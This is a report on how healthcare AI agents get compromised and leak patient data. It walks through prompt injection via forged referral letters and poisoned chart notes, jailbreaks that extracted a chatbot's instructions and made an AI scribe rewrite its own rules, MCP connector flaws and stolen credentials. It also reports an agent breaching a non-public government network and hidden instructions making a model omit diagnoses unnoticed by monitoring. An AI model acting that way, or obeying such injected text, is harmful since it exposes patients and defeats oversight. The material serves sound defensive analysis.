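# Compromised AI agents in healthcare and the leakage of patient data to connected agents

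## Health agents and the systems they connect to

A health agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that reads health data and acts through software tools. It may book an appointment, draft a nurse's notes or ask an insurer to approve a scan. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can change a record or send a message without a person stepping in. Oracle sells one to hospitals. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Jasmine Pennic, 2026) describes how nurses use it to search the chart by voice, get summaries and enter bedside observations into the record.

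Hospitals, insurers and patients run connected agents, which send each other messages, share memory or use the same tools. These agents may belong to one organisation or several. They save many phone calls and faxes, but they also move patient data, meaning any information about an identifiable patient, along paths that few people monitor. An agent is compromised when an unauthorised person steers it or uses its access. That person can then reach whatever the agent can reach, and other agents may keep accepting its messages as genuine. Data can also leak without an intruder, when an agent passes on more than the recipient needs.

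### One cycle of work

Suppose a clinic runs an agent that handles incoming paperwork. When a task arrives, such as a new document or a staff request, the software around the language model assembles a text containing the developer's standing instructions, the task, and a description of each available tool. The model has only this text and what it learned in training to work from.

The model's output may be a request to use a tool, such as looking up a patient by name and date of birth. Ordinary software, rather than the model, accesses the database to carry out the request, using the permissions the clinic gave the agent, and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. Using a tool to fetch stored documents for the model to read before it answers is called retrieval.

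This loop continues until the model produces a result, such as a chart entry or a booking. If part of the job belongs to another agent, the model also writes a hand-off message, which delegates a task or reports how one went. It draws on everything in its context to write that message, including records the software fetched for an earlier step. The user usually sees only the final answer. Hand-off messages and shared memory are internal channels, which carry information between agents without showing it to the user.

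### The record and the connections to it

The electronic health record (EHR) is the system in which a provider keeps its patients' charts, which contain diagnoses, prescriptions, test results, notes, letters and insurance details. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption of certified EHRs in the United States at 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians in 2024, up from 9% and 17% in 2008. Some of a chart is in structured fields, but much of it is free text written by many people, some of them outside the provider.

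FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the standard format and interface through which health software exchanges records. It divides a chart into "resources" such as Patient, Condition, Appointment and Coverage. A program with the right credential can request one patient's current prescriptions and receive a structured reply. The credential may cover a single patient and a single kind of resource, or nearly everything, depending on how the provider sets it up. A FHIR reply can also include free text, even a whole letter. Hospitals also use such interfaces to receive data. ONC, the US government's health-IT office, reported in a brief covering 2022 to 2024 that about half of hospitals used standards-based interfaces to let patients submit their own health data.

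Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents call outside tools and data sources. Anthropic published it in 2024, when developers were writing a separate connection for each pairing of model and tool. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools. It supplies each tool's name, inputs and plain-language description, and the model uses the description to choose a tool. A clinic might run one MCP server to connect to its EHR and rent another from the company that handles its faxes. The clinic's model then also reads the rented server's tool descriptions.

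Agent-to-agent messaging connects agents that each have their own model, instructions and permissions. Within one product, the connection may be just a shared queue. Between organisations, developers can use a protocol such as Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025. Under this protocol, an agent publishes a description of what it can do, accepts tasks, and returns messages or files. A protocol can confirm who sent a message, but not whether the sender had a legitimate reason to include a particular fact. A message in ordinary language can include any information, whereas older electronic transactions between clinics and insurers have mostly fixed fields that limit what a sender can enter.

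### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Database programmers solved a version of this problem long ago by sending commands separately from user input, which the database never executes. A language model, however, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the fetched letter and the tool's reply as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give some parts priority. But the markers are tokens too, and training makes the preferred response more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

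Prompt injection is text placed in something an agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. Telling the model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work, because legitimate medical documents are full of instructions that a paperwork agent should act on, such as "Please arrange an echocardiogram before the visit." The model has only wording and context to distinguish these from malicious instructions, and an attacker can imitate both. Training and filters make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they don't rule it out.

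### A referral letter and four agents

A family doctor refers a 58-year-old woman with chest pain on exertion to a cardiology clinic and asks for a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under exertion. The letter gives her contact details, insurance number, symptoms, test results and medications. The doctor's software also prints the entire problem list, so the letter mentions an episode of depression nine years ago and a remark about trouble at home. The letter arrives by fax, which is still common. According to slides by Patel and colleagues, 80% of US hospitals received patient information by mail or fax in 2025, slightly more than in 2018, although the share receiving it through national networks rose from 32% to 74% over the same years.

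The clinic's intake agent reads the letter, matches it to a chart and passes the case to a scheduling agent, which finds an appointment. The intake agent also asks the insurer's approval agent for prior authorisation, the insurer's advance agreement to pay. Once there is a date, a message goes to the patient's own assistant, a consumer product that manages her calendar and correspondence.

| Agent | Who runs it | What it needs | What it does not need for this task |
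|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | The clinic | The whole letter, and enough of the chart to match the patient | Other patients' charts, once it has found the match |
| Scheduling agent | The clinic | Name, contact details, type of test, urgency, any access needs | Past diagnoses, the depression, the remark about home |
| Approval agent | The insurer | Membership number, test requested, the symptoms and results that justify it | The depression, the remark about home |
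| Patient's assistant | A technology company the patient has chosen | Date, place, how to prepare, the insurer's decision | The rest of the chart, unless she asks for it |

The third column lists each agent's allowed set, which is the data fields its task needs and therefore the only ones it may pass on. Only the intake agent has a good reason to see the whole letter. It also reads outside text before anyone has checked it, so the agent that sees the most patient data is also the most exposed to untrusted text.

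The clinic can configure its own two agents, but it can't control how the insurer's agent stores what it receives or what the technology company does with a message once the patient's assistant has it. The channels for sending data to that assistant are largely in place. *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites government figures showing that in 2024, 84% of hospitals let patients transmit their records to third parties and 92% offered secure messaging with providers.

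Administrative work gives clinics a reason to want these agents. Patel and colleagues summarise a 2024 questionnaire of US family physicians in which about three quarters reported a substantial burden from at least one of three tasks: documentation after hours, prior authorisation, and tracking down information from elsewhere. About 15% reported all three.

### Exposure, disclosure and harm

People use "leak" for several different events. If the intake agent forwards the entire letter to the scheduling agent, the history of depression enters that agent's memory and logs, where booking staff might read it. This is exposure inside a system, and the clinic can still delete the copy. If the intake agent attaches the same letter to the approval request, the data crosses a boundary without authorization, and the clinic cannot take it back. Harm to the patient is a separate event, which happens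 if, for example, a stranger uses the details to defraud her, or her employer learns of the depression.

Most exposures probably never lead to harm. Harm can also occur without a leak. A compromised agent that cancels a patient's echocardiogram discloses nothing, but may harm her more than leaking an extra paragraph of her record would. An experiment that counts surplus facts in hand-off messages therefore measures exposure, and little can be inferred from its percentages about how many patients would be harmed. The law distinguishes between these events in its own way.

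A case from Ontario shows how two of them can happen at once. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how an AI note-taker joined a hospital's online liver-disease rounds in September 2024 without anyone breaking into a system. It joined through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the summary and transcript to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. Sending the data to those twelve took it outside the hospital, while sending it to the others was at most an exposure within the hospital.

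### The adversaries

The attacker who needs the least access is an outsider with no password who can place text where an agent will read it, such as in a forged referral, an email or a web page. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experts' concern that an outsider could use injected prompts to take control of an agent supervised by a physician, look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems. The experts describe a possible attack rather than an actual incident.

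A user with a login has narrow but legitimate access. A patient, or someone who has stolen a patient's password, might try to get a clinic's chatbot to reveal another patient's appointments. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, has wider access. Agents appeal to insiders because one request can gather information that would otherwise take an afternoon of opening charts. Some insiders can also edit the agent's standing instructions.

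Risk can also come from the suppliers of the models, MCP servers and scheduling products that a clinic depends on. A supplier may be dishonest, but it is probably more common for an attacker to break into an honest one. Hospitals rely heavily on suppliers for generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 85% of hospitals with generative AI used models from third-party developers, while 61% used models from their EHR's developer.

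Some incidents, such as the one involving the Ontario note-taker, have no adversary. Bettelheim relays another example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In its account, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia in the summer of 2026 breached non-public parts of a government network holding information on the country's universal health programme.

### How far deployment has gone

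In September 2026 the company Imprivata released a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders who oversee identity security or AI strategy. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 28% said their organisation had deployed agentic AI, 44% were running pilots or proofs of concept, and another 21% expected to deploy it within a year. Bettelheim describes the 28% as having agents in production.

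The 72% in the headline of *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) covers all those who reported that "AI tools or agents" go into use without formal IT approval "at least occasionally", which would include an organization that adopts one unapproved transcription app a year. The narrower finding that 37% take an ad hoc or unapproved approach to giving agents their identities and permissions bears more directly on compromise.

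Imprivata, which sponsored the survey, sells access-control products and has announced one for managing the identities of AI agents, so it gains from a finding that hospitals have lost track of their agents. An outside research firm, Vanson Bourne, conducted the survey, which reduces concern about how the interviews were done but does not remove Imprivata's interest in which questions were asked.

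Other counts of agents are lower, and most date from some months earlier. McKinsey's *Generative AI in healthcare* reports that 19% of US healthcare leaders said their organisations had implemented agentic AI in the last quarter of 2025, while 51% were pursuing proofs of concept. Its sample included health technology firms, which were ahead of the other respondents. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) cites a Microsoft study from December 2025 in which only 3% of health system leaders were actively deploying agents and about three quarters were piloting or exploring them. KLAS Research, which interviews buyers of health software, had more than 3,000 respondents that month, of whom 17 mentioned agentic AI and only one organisation was using it (HIT Consultant, 2025). Georgia CEO's *Deloitte Report Reveals an Emerging 'AI Divide' in Health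 Care* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 61% of leaders "already building or implementing" agentic AI, but this includes projects not yet used with patients.

Some of this spread may reflect real growth during 2026, but more of it probably comes from differences in whom each firm surveyed and how respondents interpreted "agentic".

The best independent figures come from Richwine and colleagues, who work for ONC and two universities. They analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals, weighted to represent the country, and found that 77% used generative AI in 2025. The share using generative AI integrated with the EHR was 61%, roughly double the previous year's 31.5% reported in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). The survey did not count agents separately, but it did ask about the tasks in the referral example.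 It found that 53% of hospitals used AI to help with scheduling, 32% had a patient-facing chatbot and 30% used AI to generate prior authorisations. These shares are better read as upper limits on the use of agents for these tasks in 2025, because a tool that drafts an authorisation for a clerk to send is not acting by itself.

Two other sources, like Imprivata, report unapproved use of AI tools. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a publisher that sells clinical software, surveyed US health professionals and administrators and found that 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 healthcare leaders had discovered an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. These figures don't count agents specifically, but they suggest that a hospital's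 own list of its AI tools is probably incomplete.

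## Taking over a health agent through the text it reads

The clinic's intake agent reads referral letters before staff do, and it would read a forged one the same way. To get text to the model, an attacker needs a plausible letterhead and the clinic's fax number, which is usually public.

An attacker can also write to the clinic through its patient portal, either as a patient or with a patient's stolen password. The chart's free-text fields are another route, since nurses, outside specialists and sometimes patients fill them in. Agents also retrieve treatment guidelines and insurers' coverage rules, so a person who alters one of these documents reaches every agent that fetches it. Staff may not be able to see the added text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists zero-width characters, file metadata and images among the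 places where an attacker can hide an instruction.

### From a forged letter to an action

Suppose the forged letter refers a real patient for an echocardiogram and includes, among its clinical paragraphs, a sentence meant for the model. The clinic's software converts the fax to text and adds it to the model's input alongside the standing instructions. If the model treats the attacker's sentence as an instruction, it may next request the patient's full chart, although the task only requires matching a name and date of birth. The software checks the agent's permissions and allows the request, because the clinic lets the agent open charts for its ordinary work. The attacker has not stolen a password, and the access log shows the intake agent opening a chart, which it does routinely.

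What happens next depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only draft a summary for a nurse will produce a bad draft. One that can also send faxes or message the insurer's approval agent can disclose the chart, and one that can edit the calendar can cancel the echocardiogram. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents this kind of sequence as a tree, in which an attacker who wants to leak health records must first gain a channel into the model's input and then carry out the injection. A defender can make either step harder, or limit the data the agent can reach in case both succeed. The paper is a risk assessment of a typical hospital assistant and did not involve attacking a running system.

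An injection can also remain after the faxed letter that carried it is deleted. The intake agent writes chart entries, and if one repeats the attacker's sentence, or a conclusion the model drew from it, the next agent to retrieve the chart reads it as the clinic's own note. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) points out that clinical notes also contain text copied from earlier notes and other systems. A false entry can therefore spread through a chart with no further effort from the attacker.

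### Tests of medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, JAMA Network Open) reports the best-known medical figure for prompt injection, a success rate of 94.4%. The researchers simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a model. Partway through 108 of them, their software added an instruction to the patient's message; the other 108 were controls. The added text drew on the patient's own details in the milder scenarios and cited invented studies or guidelines in the most dangerous ones. The researchers counted an injection as successful if the model's main recommendation in the next turn was unsafe.

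That happened in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and 4 of the 108 controls. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice was still there two turns later. Five of the twelve scenarios involved only red ginseng, which the models recommended every time. Without those five, the attack still succeeded in 57 of 63 conversations, or about 90%.

The three models were small and cheap: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Only Claude 3 Haiku resisted every attempt in any scenario, refusing all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. In October 2025 the team tried a refined attack with the thalidomide scenario on the leading models of the time. It worked in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs per model in one scenario show that the attack is possible,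 but they are too few to estimate its success rate reliably. The refined attack also assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser changed the outgoing message, which gives an attacker much more control than sending a fax. Neither experiment placed the attack in a letter or a chart.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) comes closer to the referral example. Its Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark has 9,697 cases built from medical exam questions and research abstracts, but only 1,226 contain an attack. In 644 of these, the attack is in the user's question (direct injection). In the other 582, it is in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update. The rest are harmless or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model refuse legitimate requests.

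A second language model grades the clinical harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share of attacked cases graded 3 or 4. The benchmark's attack success rate also counts cases graded 2.

The attack's measured success depends heavily on the harm threshold. Across 13 open models with no defence, most of them released in 2023 and 2024, direct injection led to serious harm in 64% to 98.5% of cases. For retrieved documents the range was 1.6% to 64%. The lowest figure was for Qwen-2.5-32B, a general-purpose model, but poisoned documents led it to give an answer of at least moderate harm in 59.4% of cases. The attack therefore usually worked on this model if moderate harm counts, and almost never did if only serious harm counts. Several older models tuned on medical text did worst, with serious harm from retrieved documents in 39% to 64% of cases.

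These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The grading model returned unusable output for about 27% of the attacked cases, and Lee, Jang and Choi counted all of those as unsafe, which raises the rates. Their 8,515 gradings amount to 131 attacked cases for each model and defence setting, so a single percentage rests on about 65 cases. The poisoned document is also always in the model's input, so the benchmark measures what happens after a system retrieves such a document, not how often it would retrieve one.

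### When every agent reads the same record

A group of agents may be harder to fool than a single model, since one agent can catch another's mistake. Sakib and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with two systems in which several agents discuss a medical case. MDAgents gives each case to a single agent or a team, depending on its complexity, and MedAgents has a group of specialist agents talk until they agree. The researchers took 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a passage to the end of each patient's record, arguing for a wrong answer chosen at random. Of the eight kinds of passage, two gave the model a command and six used only persuasion, such as citing a consensus of specialists. The researchers count all eight as prompt injection.

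With Qwen3.8-27B, correct answers changed to the attacker's choice in 28.7% of cases for a single model, 26.8% for MDAgents and 21.7% for MedAgents. With the older Llama-3.3-70B, the rate was higher for MDAgents (60.9%) than for the single model (52.2%).

Discussion helps when the agents make different mistakes, because the majority can outvote the one that is wrong. Here, though, every agent had read the same added passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack and almost two thirds of the records with one. A second agent can independently check the first only if it has not read the attacker's text. In the referral example, the scheduling agent would receive a few fields from the intake agent and never see the letter.

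### From wrong advice to leaked data

All of these experiments score clinical answers. They don't measure disclosure, because none gives a model real patient data to protect or a way to send it anywhere.

Some of these findings should still apply to leaks, because both attacks begin with text inside a document changing what the model does. The percentages do not carry over, and the rates for leaks could be higher or lower. Recommending thalidomide in pregnancy goes against a great deal of safety training, whereas forwarding documents is a paperwork agent's normal work, so the agent may be less likely to refuse an instruction to forward one. But a leak, unlike a bad answer, also requires access to the data and a channel to the attacker, and ordinary software can block either one regardless of what the model writes.

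The whole sequence is possible in a commercial product. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025), a British family doctor's essay on the risk to general practice, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. If an attacker sent an email containing a suitable prompt, the assistant could send its user's information back without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. The attacker can also be the system's own user. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review from October 2026, gives the hypothetical example of a user who prompts a poorly secured hospital system to list every patient with HIV.

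HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes the nearest case in healthcare, which comes from the security company's own research. It reports no theft by criminals. In autumn 2025, one of HiddenLayer's researchers noticed a physician using an AI scribe, a program that writes up consultations, and within two hours the company's team had worked out an attack on it. According to HiddenLayer, the product documented visits for more than two million patients a week in several countries.

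The attack began with instructions hidden in a record that a clinician might import, such as a referral letter. These instructions took control of the scribe's model. The product then passed the model's output, unchecked, to a service that creates PDF files. That service had a conventional software flaw that let an attacker use crafted input to read files on the maker's own systems. According to HiddenLayer, an attacker could have accessed cloud credentials, connections to major EHR systems and two weeks of consultation transcripts. If the PDF service had been secure, the same injection might have produced only a false note.

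HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, is the only source for these findings. It does not name the scribe's maker, include a response from it or mention a fix. It is also unclear whether the researchers opened any real transcripts. The steps are plausible and described in fair detail, and they support the claim that text in a referral letter can lead to the exposure of patient data in a widely used product, but not that any patient data was stolen.

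### Two products that their own users manipulated

In March 2026, Mindgard, a security firm that sells AI testing, published two demonstrations that people often cite alongside HiddenLayer's. In both, the tester acted as the product's user and typed the manipulation into the chat instead of hiding it in a record.

Doctronic is a US company whose chatbot advises patients. Its technology also renews some prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's sign-off. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that testers got the public chatbot to recite about sixty pages of its standing instructions. They then gave it fake regulatory bulletins, which it accepted. Among other things, it adopted a standard dose of the opioid OxyContin that Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) puts at three times the typical level for most adults.

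When a user asks for a consultation with a physician, the chatbot writes a summary for the physician to read first. The false dose went into this summary as the chatbot's own recommendation. Doctronic also stored the summary and added it to the model's input in later chats, so the dose reappeared in new conversations without further manipulation. A poisoned chart entry would persist in the same way, although here the false dose stayed within an account the testers had created.

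Doctronic's co-chief executives replied that Mindgard had not tested the system used in Utah. They told MedCity News, in *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), that the Utah system takes the list of medications from the patient's records and can only renew drugs that have already been prescribed and are on a list of 190. One of them, Matt Pavelle, told Axios that all Doctronic programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, and that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions nationwide. Utah's AI office also defended the pilot's safeguards. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

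If the Utah limits work as described, they address the prescription risk well, because they are enforced in software that the model cannot override. They don't address the risk from the summaries, where safety depends on a physician noticing a wrong dose in a tidy, professional-looking note. Doctronic also handled the report poorly, at least by Mindgard's timeline. Its support system closed the ticket twice, the second time after Mindgard had written that the problem remained.

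The other product was Heidi, an Australian AI scribe available to about 1,250 clinicians in New Zealand's emergency departments. In Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, testers got the scribe to write itself new instructions without the old restrictions. It then offered a diagnosis for an invented patient, which its original instructions forbade, and explained how a doctor might steal a patient's identity.

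In Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, called the post "an overclaim". Welsh pointed out that a user would have to manipulate their own session and then choose to act on the result, and said the company had found the problem and developed fixes before Mindgard got in touch. Health New Zealand said the test had put no patient information at risk. Mindgard accessed no patient records and confirmed on 1 March that the fix worked. The evidence on patient data supports Heidi's makers. But the test shows that a rule written into a model's standing instructions, such as a ban on diagnosing, is a weak control when nothing outside the model enforces it.

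### Defences that act on the model or its input

The easiest defence is to change the prompt, for instance by adding a warning or clearly marking where the record begins and ends. Filters are separate programs that look for injected text before the model answers. Developers can also train the model to follow only the trusted instruction. Sakib and colleagues compared examples of all three types and a new defence of their own. The table gives the share of correct answers that the attacker changed in MDAgents.

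| Defence | What it does | With Qwen3.8-27B | With Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning | Adds a caution to the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Delimiters | Mark off the record from the instructions | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Flags suspect records, which then get no answer | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | Flags suspect records, which then get no answer | 18.3% | 37.0% |
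| PromptArmor | Finds and removes injected text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | A Llama model trained to resist injection | Not tested | 54.7% |
| Check against findings | Removes judgements that the patient's findings don't support | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Delimiters did not help, and the warning helped only Qwen. Meta-SecAlign gave little protection and lowered MDAgents' accuracy on records without an attack from 81.4% to 61.9%. The filters worked better, but mainly against commands. A note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even with whichever existing defence worked best against it. Such a note reads like a colleague's and contains no command for a filter to detect.

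The check against findings is based on a test of models that had followed an injected passage. Researchers showed the model the passage again and asked whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases, so it could often spot the problem when asked directly but had not done so while answering the original question.

In one case, a note injected into the record of a newborn exposed to HIV changed the system's advice from preventive medication to reassurance. In the defence, a small model first sorts the record's sentences into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A larger model then checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer. The injected note did, so the larger model checked each judgement against the findings alone and rejected the note. The software deleted the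 note, and the system's new answer again recommended preventive medication. The extra processing costs about $2 per 1,000 records.

With the defence in place, an attacker who can see the system's answers and rewrite the text up to five times succeeds in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without it. The check can also delete true notes that the model lacks the knowledge to confirm. On the hardest set of questions, which came from a different benchmark, adding a truthful passage raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the defence lowered it to 52%. The records came from exam questions, which are much shorter and cleaner than real charts.

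A check built for clinical judgements would probably do little to stop an intake agent from following an instruction to disclose data, because no symptom or test result can show whether "send a copy to this number" is a legitimate request. The clinic would need to compare the number with a list it already trusts.

Lee, Jang and Choi also tried four simple defences on their benchmark. Rewriting the user's question to remove commands cut serious harm from direct injection in Qwen-2.5-72B from 65.7% to 50.7%, the lowest rate for any model. Telling the model to prioritise its standing instructions cut serious harm from retrieved documents in the same model from 7.8% to 1.6%, but raised serious harm from direct injection in Llama-3.1-8B from 76.1% to 86.6%. Combining defences made one medical model, Meditron-70B, refuse 33.6% of harmless questions, up from 16%. The researchers describe these defences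 as diagnostic tools rather than finished products, but the uneven results are still a reason for a clinic to test a defence on the model it uses.

Checking the model's answers afterwards offers limited protection. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, hid a style guide in 50 hospital discharge letters that led the model Gemma-3-27B to write soothing summaries and leave out diagnoses. A second model that read only the summaries flagged 2 of the 50. Two physicians who rated a sample of the answers flagged almost none of those with omissions, since an omission isn't visible in the answer itself.

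The researchers then used another model to translate Gemma's internal activity into plain language, and the judge that read those descriptions flagged 49 of the 50. The method did much worse when the hidden text promoted a particular drug using control tokens, the markers that structure a model's input. Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 of those cases, and the judge flagged only 7. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a clinic that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

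None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the nearest substitute is the 15 runs on the leading models of October 2025. Newer models may well resist better. In the experiments by Sakib and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B gave in less than half as often as the older Llama when both ran MDAgents. But even a better model can't catch every false fact. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a physical sign, in each of 300 simulated cases to see whether models would build on it. Hauke and colleagues report that models build on such details in 50% to 82% of cases. A stronger model should recognise a test that does not exist. But if a forged letter gives a believable result for a real test, the model can't tell from the letter alone that the result is false, and someone has to check with the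 laboratory or the doctor who supposedly sent it.

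## Compromise through connectors, credentials and unapproved agents

An attacker who can't fool the intake agent can try to bypass it. The agent reaches the EHR through ordinary software, using a credential the clinic issued, and either may have a weakness unrelated to the model. Someone who steals the credential can open charts without using the agent. Staff can also use an AI tool the clinic hasn't reviewed, and patient data may then leave the clinic even without an attacker.

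A better model does little to close these routes, but most of them are easier to fix than prompt injection because a programmer can add a missing check and test that it works.

### A flaw in a connector to patient records

On 14 July 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published a security bulletin about a flaw in one of its MCP servers. The server connects AI assistants to HealthLake, its service for storing health records in FHIR format. The bulletin, *CVE-2026-15643* (2026), is named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

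When a search for a patient's laboratory results finds too many to return at once, the server sends the first page with a marker for the next. The agent sends the marker back to get the next page, and the server uses it to work out where to send its next request. That request should always go to HealthLake, but server versions before 0.0.14 did not check that it would. A user could alter the marker to direct the request to their own computer and collect the server's temporary AWS credentials there. Making a trusted server send a request that an attacker has chosen is called server-side request forgery.

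The attacker had to be someone the server already accepted as a user, such as an employee or a person with an employee's stolen login. An agent that obeyed a forged letter might also have been able to send the altered marker, since the agent normally handles these markers, but AWS does not discuss this. In the bulletin, AWS thanks Marios Gyftos for working with it on the problem and does not mention any actual theft.

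The server's read-only setting blocked only the server's own tools for changing records. It did not limit what the credentials allowed, so a thief could use them to connect directly to AWS and edit records if they permitted editing. AWS therefore told operators not to rely on the setting "as a security boundary".

Even if AWS itself makes a credential read-only, a thief can still copy every chart it can access. To prevent that, the clinic has to limit which records the credential can access. The bulletin warns against permissions that apply to every resource in an account, when the agent may need only one store of records.

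Version 0.0.14 fixed the flaw. AWS recommended upgrading and asked developers who had adapted the code to patch their own copies. It advised anyone who could not upgrade immediately to cut the server's permissions to the minimum. It also suggested that operators who thought they had run an affected version consider replacing the credentials. Temporary credentials expire on their own, which limits how long a thief can use them, but copying many records may not take long.

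### Three database connectors with older mistakes

Akamai, which sells security services, used an automated tool to examine about 300 official MCP servers and reported flaws in three that connect agents to databases. None of the three is a health product, but a hospital could use any of them to let an agent query its data.

| MCP server | The flaw | What an attacker could get | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
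| AWS HealthLake | Did not check where the next page of results was | The server's temporary credentials | Fixed in July 2026 |
| Apache Doris | Checked the query but not the database name sent with it | Control of the database | Patched in December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot | Accepted network requests without a login and barely checked queries | Any table, and possibly the whole database | Optional login added in October 2025; the weak query check remains |
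| Alibaba RDS | Accepted requests without a login | Table names and database structure | Alibaba declined to fix it |

Programmers have known about these kinds of mistakes for decades. The Doris server had quite elaborate security, with verified logins, clearance levels and a program that inspected queries, but it still let an attacker insert commands through the one field it did not check. The Pinot flaw received a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. StarTree, the company behind the Pinot server, added a login option two weeks after Akamai first contacted it, but the option protects only operators who turn it on.

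Alibaba's decision is easier to defend than it may look, because its server revealed a database's structure but not its contents. In a hospital, however, table names could show an attacker where to find the psychiatric notes.

Akamai found three flawed servers in about 300, but more could be unsafe, because an automated search misses things and Akamai does not report how many of the others had lesser problems. It calls the three "representative samples of a broader problem", though it sells security services and so has an interest in that conclusion. Its explanation of the cause is more useful than the count. The MCP standard leaves each developer to decide how a server checks its users, where it keeps credentials and how much access the server has to the database behind it. A clinic can therefore infer very little about a product's safety from its support for MCP.

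### Stolen credentials

A clinic's agents are likely to hold several credentials, including the one that the HealthLake flaw exposed. The intake agent needs one for the EHR, another for the fax service and probably a third for the insurer. An attacker may find them in a configuration file, a log or a supplier's systems. For example, HiddenLayer's attack on the AI scribe potentially gave access to cloud credentials and connections to major EHR systems.

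If the EHR checks only the agent's credential, it can't distinguish the agent from a thief who has stolen that credential. Opening 400 charts at three in the morning would be suspicious for a receptionist, but an agent that works through a backlog overnight might do it every week. The thief can also access everything the credential covers, whereas someone who manipulates the agent can act only through its tools, and only if the model follows their instructions.

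The clinic can limit what a thief could gain from an agent's credentials. One way is to give the agent a delegated token, a short-lived credential that lets it act for a named person within that person's permissions. If a receptionist asks the scheduling agent to move an appointment, the token covers only what the receptionist may do and expires soon afterwards. A permanent key to the whole EHR would be simpler to set up, but its theft would do much more harm. The clinic can also keep credentials out of the agent altogether by having a separate program add them to approved requests. Judging by the Imprivata survey, many organisations are probably some way from doing either.

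### Agents that accept a false identity

An agent also has to know who is giving it instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is a red-teaming study, in which researchers act as attackers. Twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat access. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, accepted an impostor who had copied an owner's display name, and disclosed 124 email records.

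In most chat programs, users can change their display name but not their account number. Suppose someone enters a clinic's staff chat under the practice manager's name and asks the scheduling agent for tomorrow's patient list. If the agent's software passes the model only the name and the message, the model cannot verify who sent it. It can assess whether the message sounds like the manager, but an impostor can imitate the manager's style. The software can check the sender's identity by comparing the account number with a staff list before the model reads the message.

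It is harder to stop an agent from obeying the wrong person in a clinic than in a laboratory where each agent has an owner. Receptionists, doctors, patients and the insurer's agent all have good reasons to instruct the scheduling agent, and each is entitled to different things. For example, a patient may move her own appointment but must not learn who has the next one. The agent's software therefore has to verify who is asking and check what they are allowed to do. Delegated tokens also help here, because an agent that uses a patient's own permissions to answer her can't open someone else's chart, even if she persuades the model that she is a nurse.

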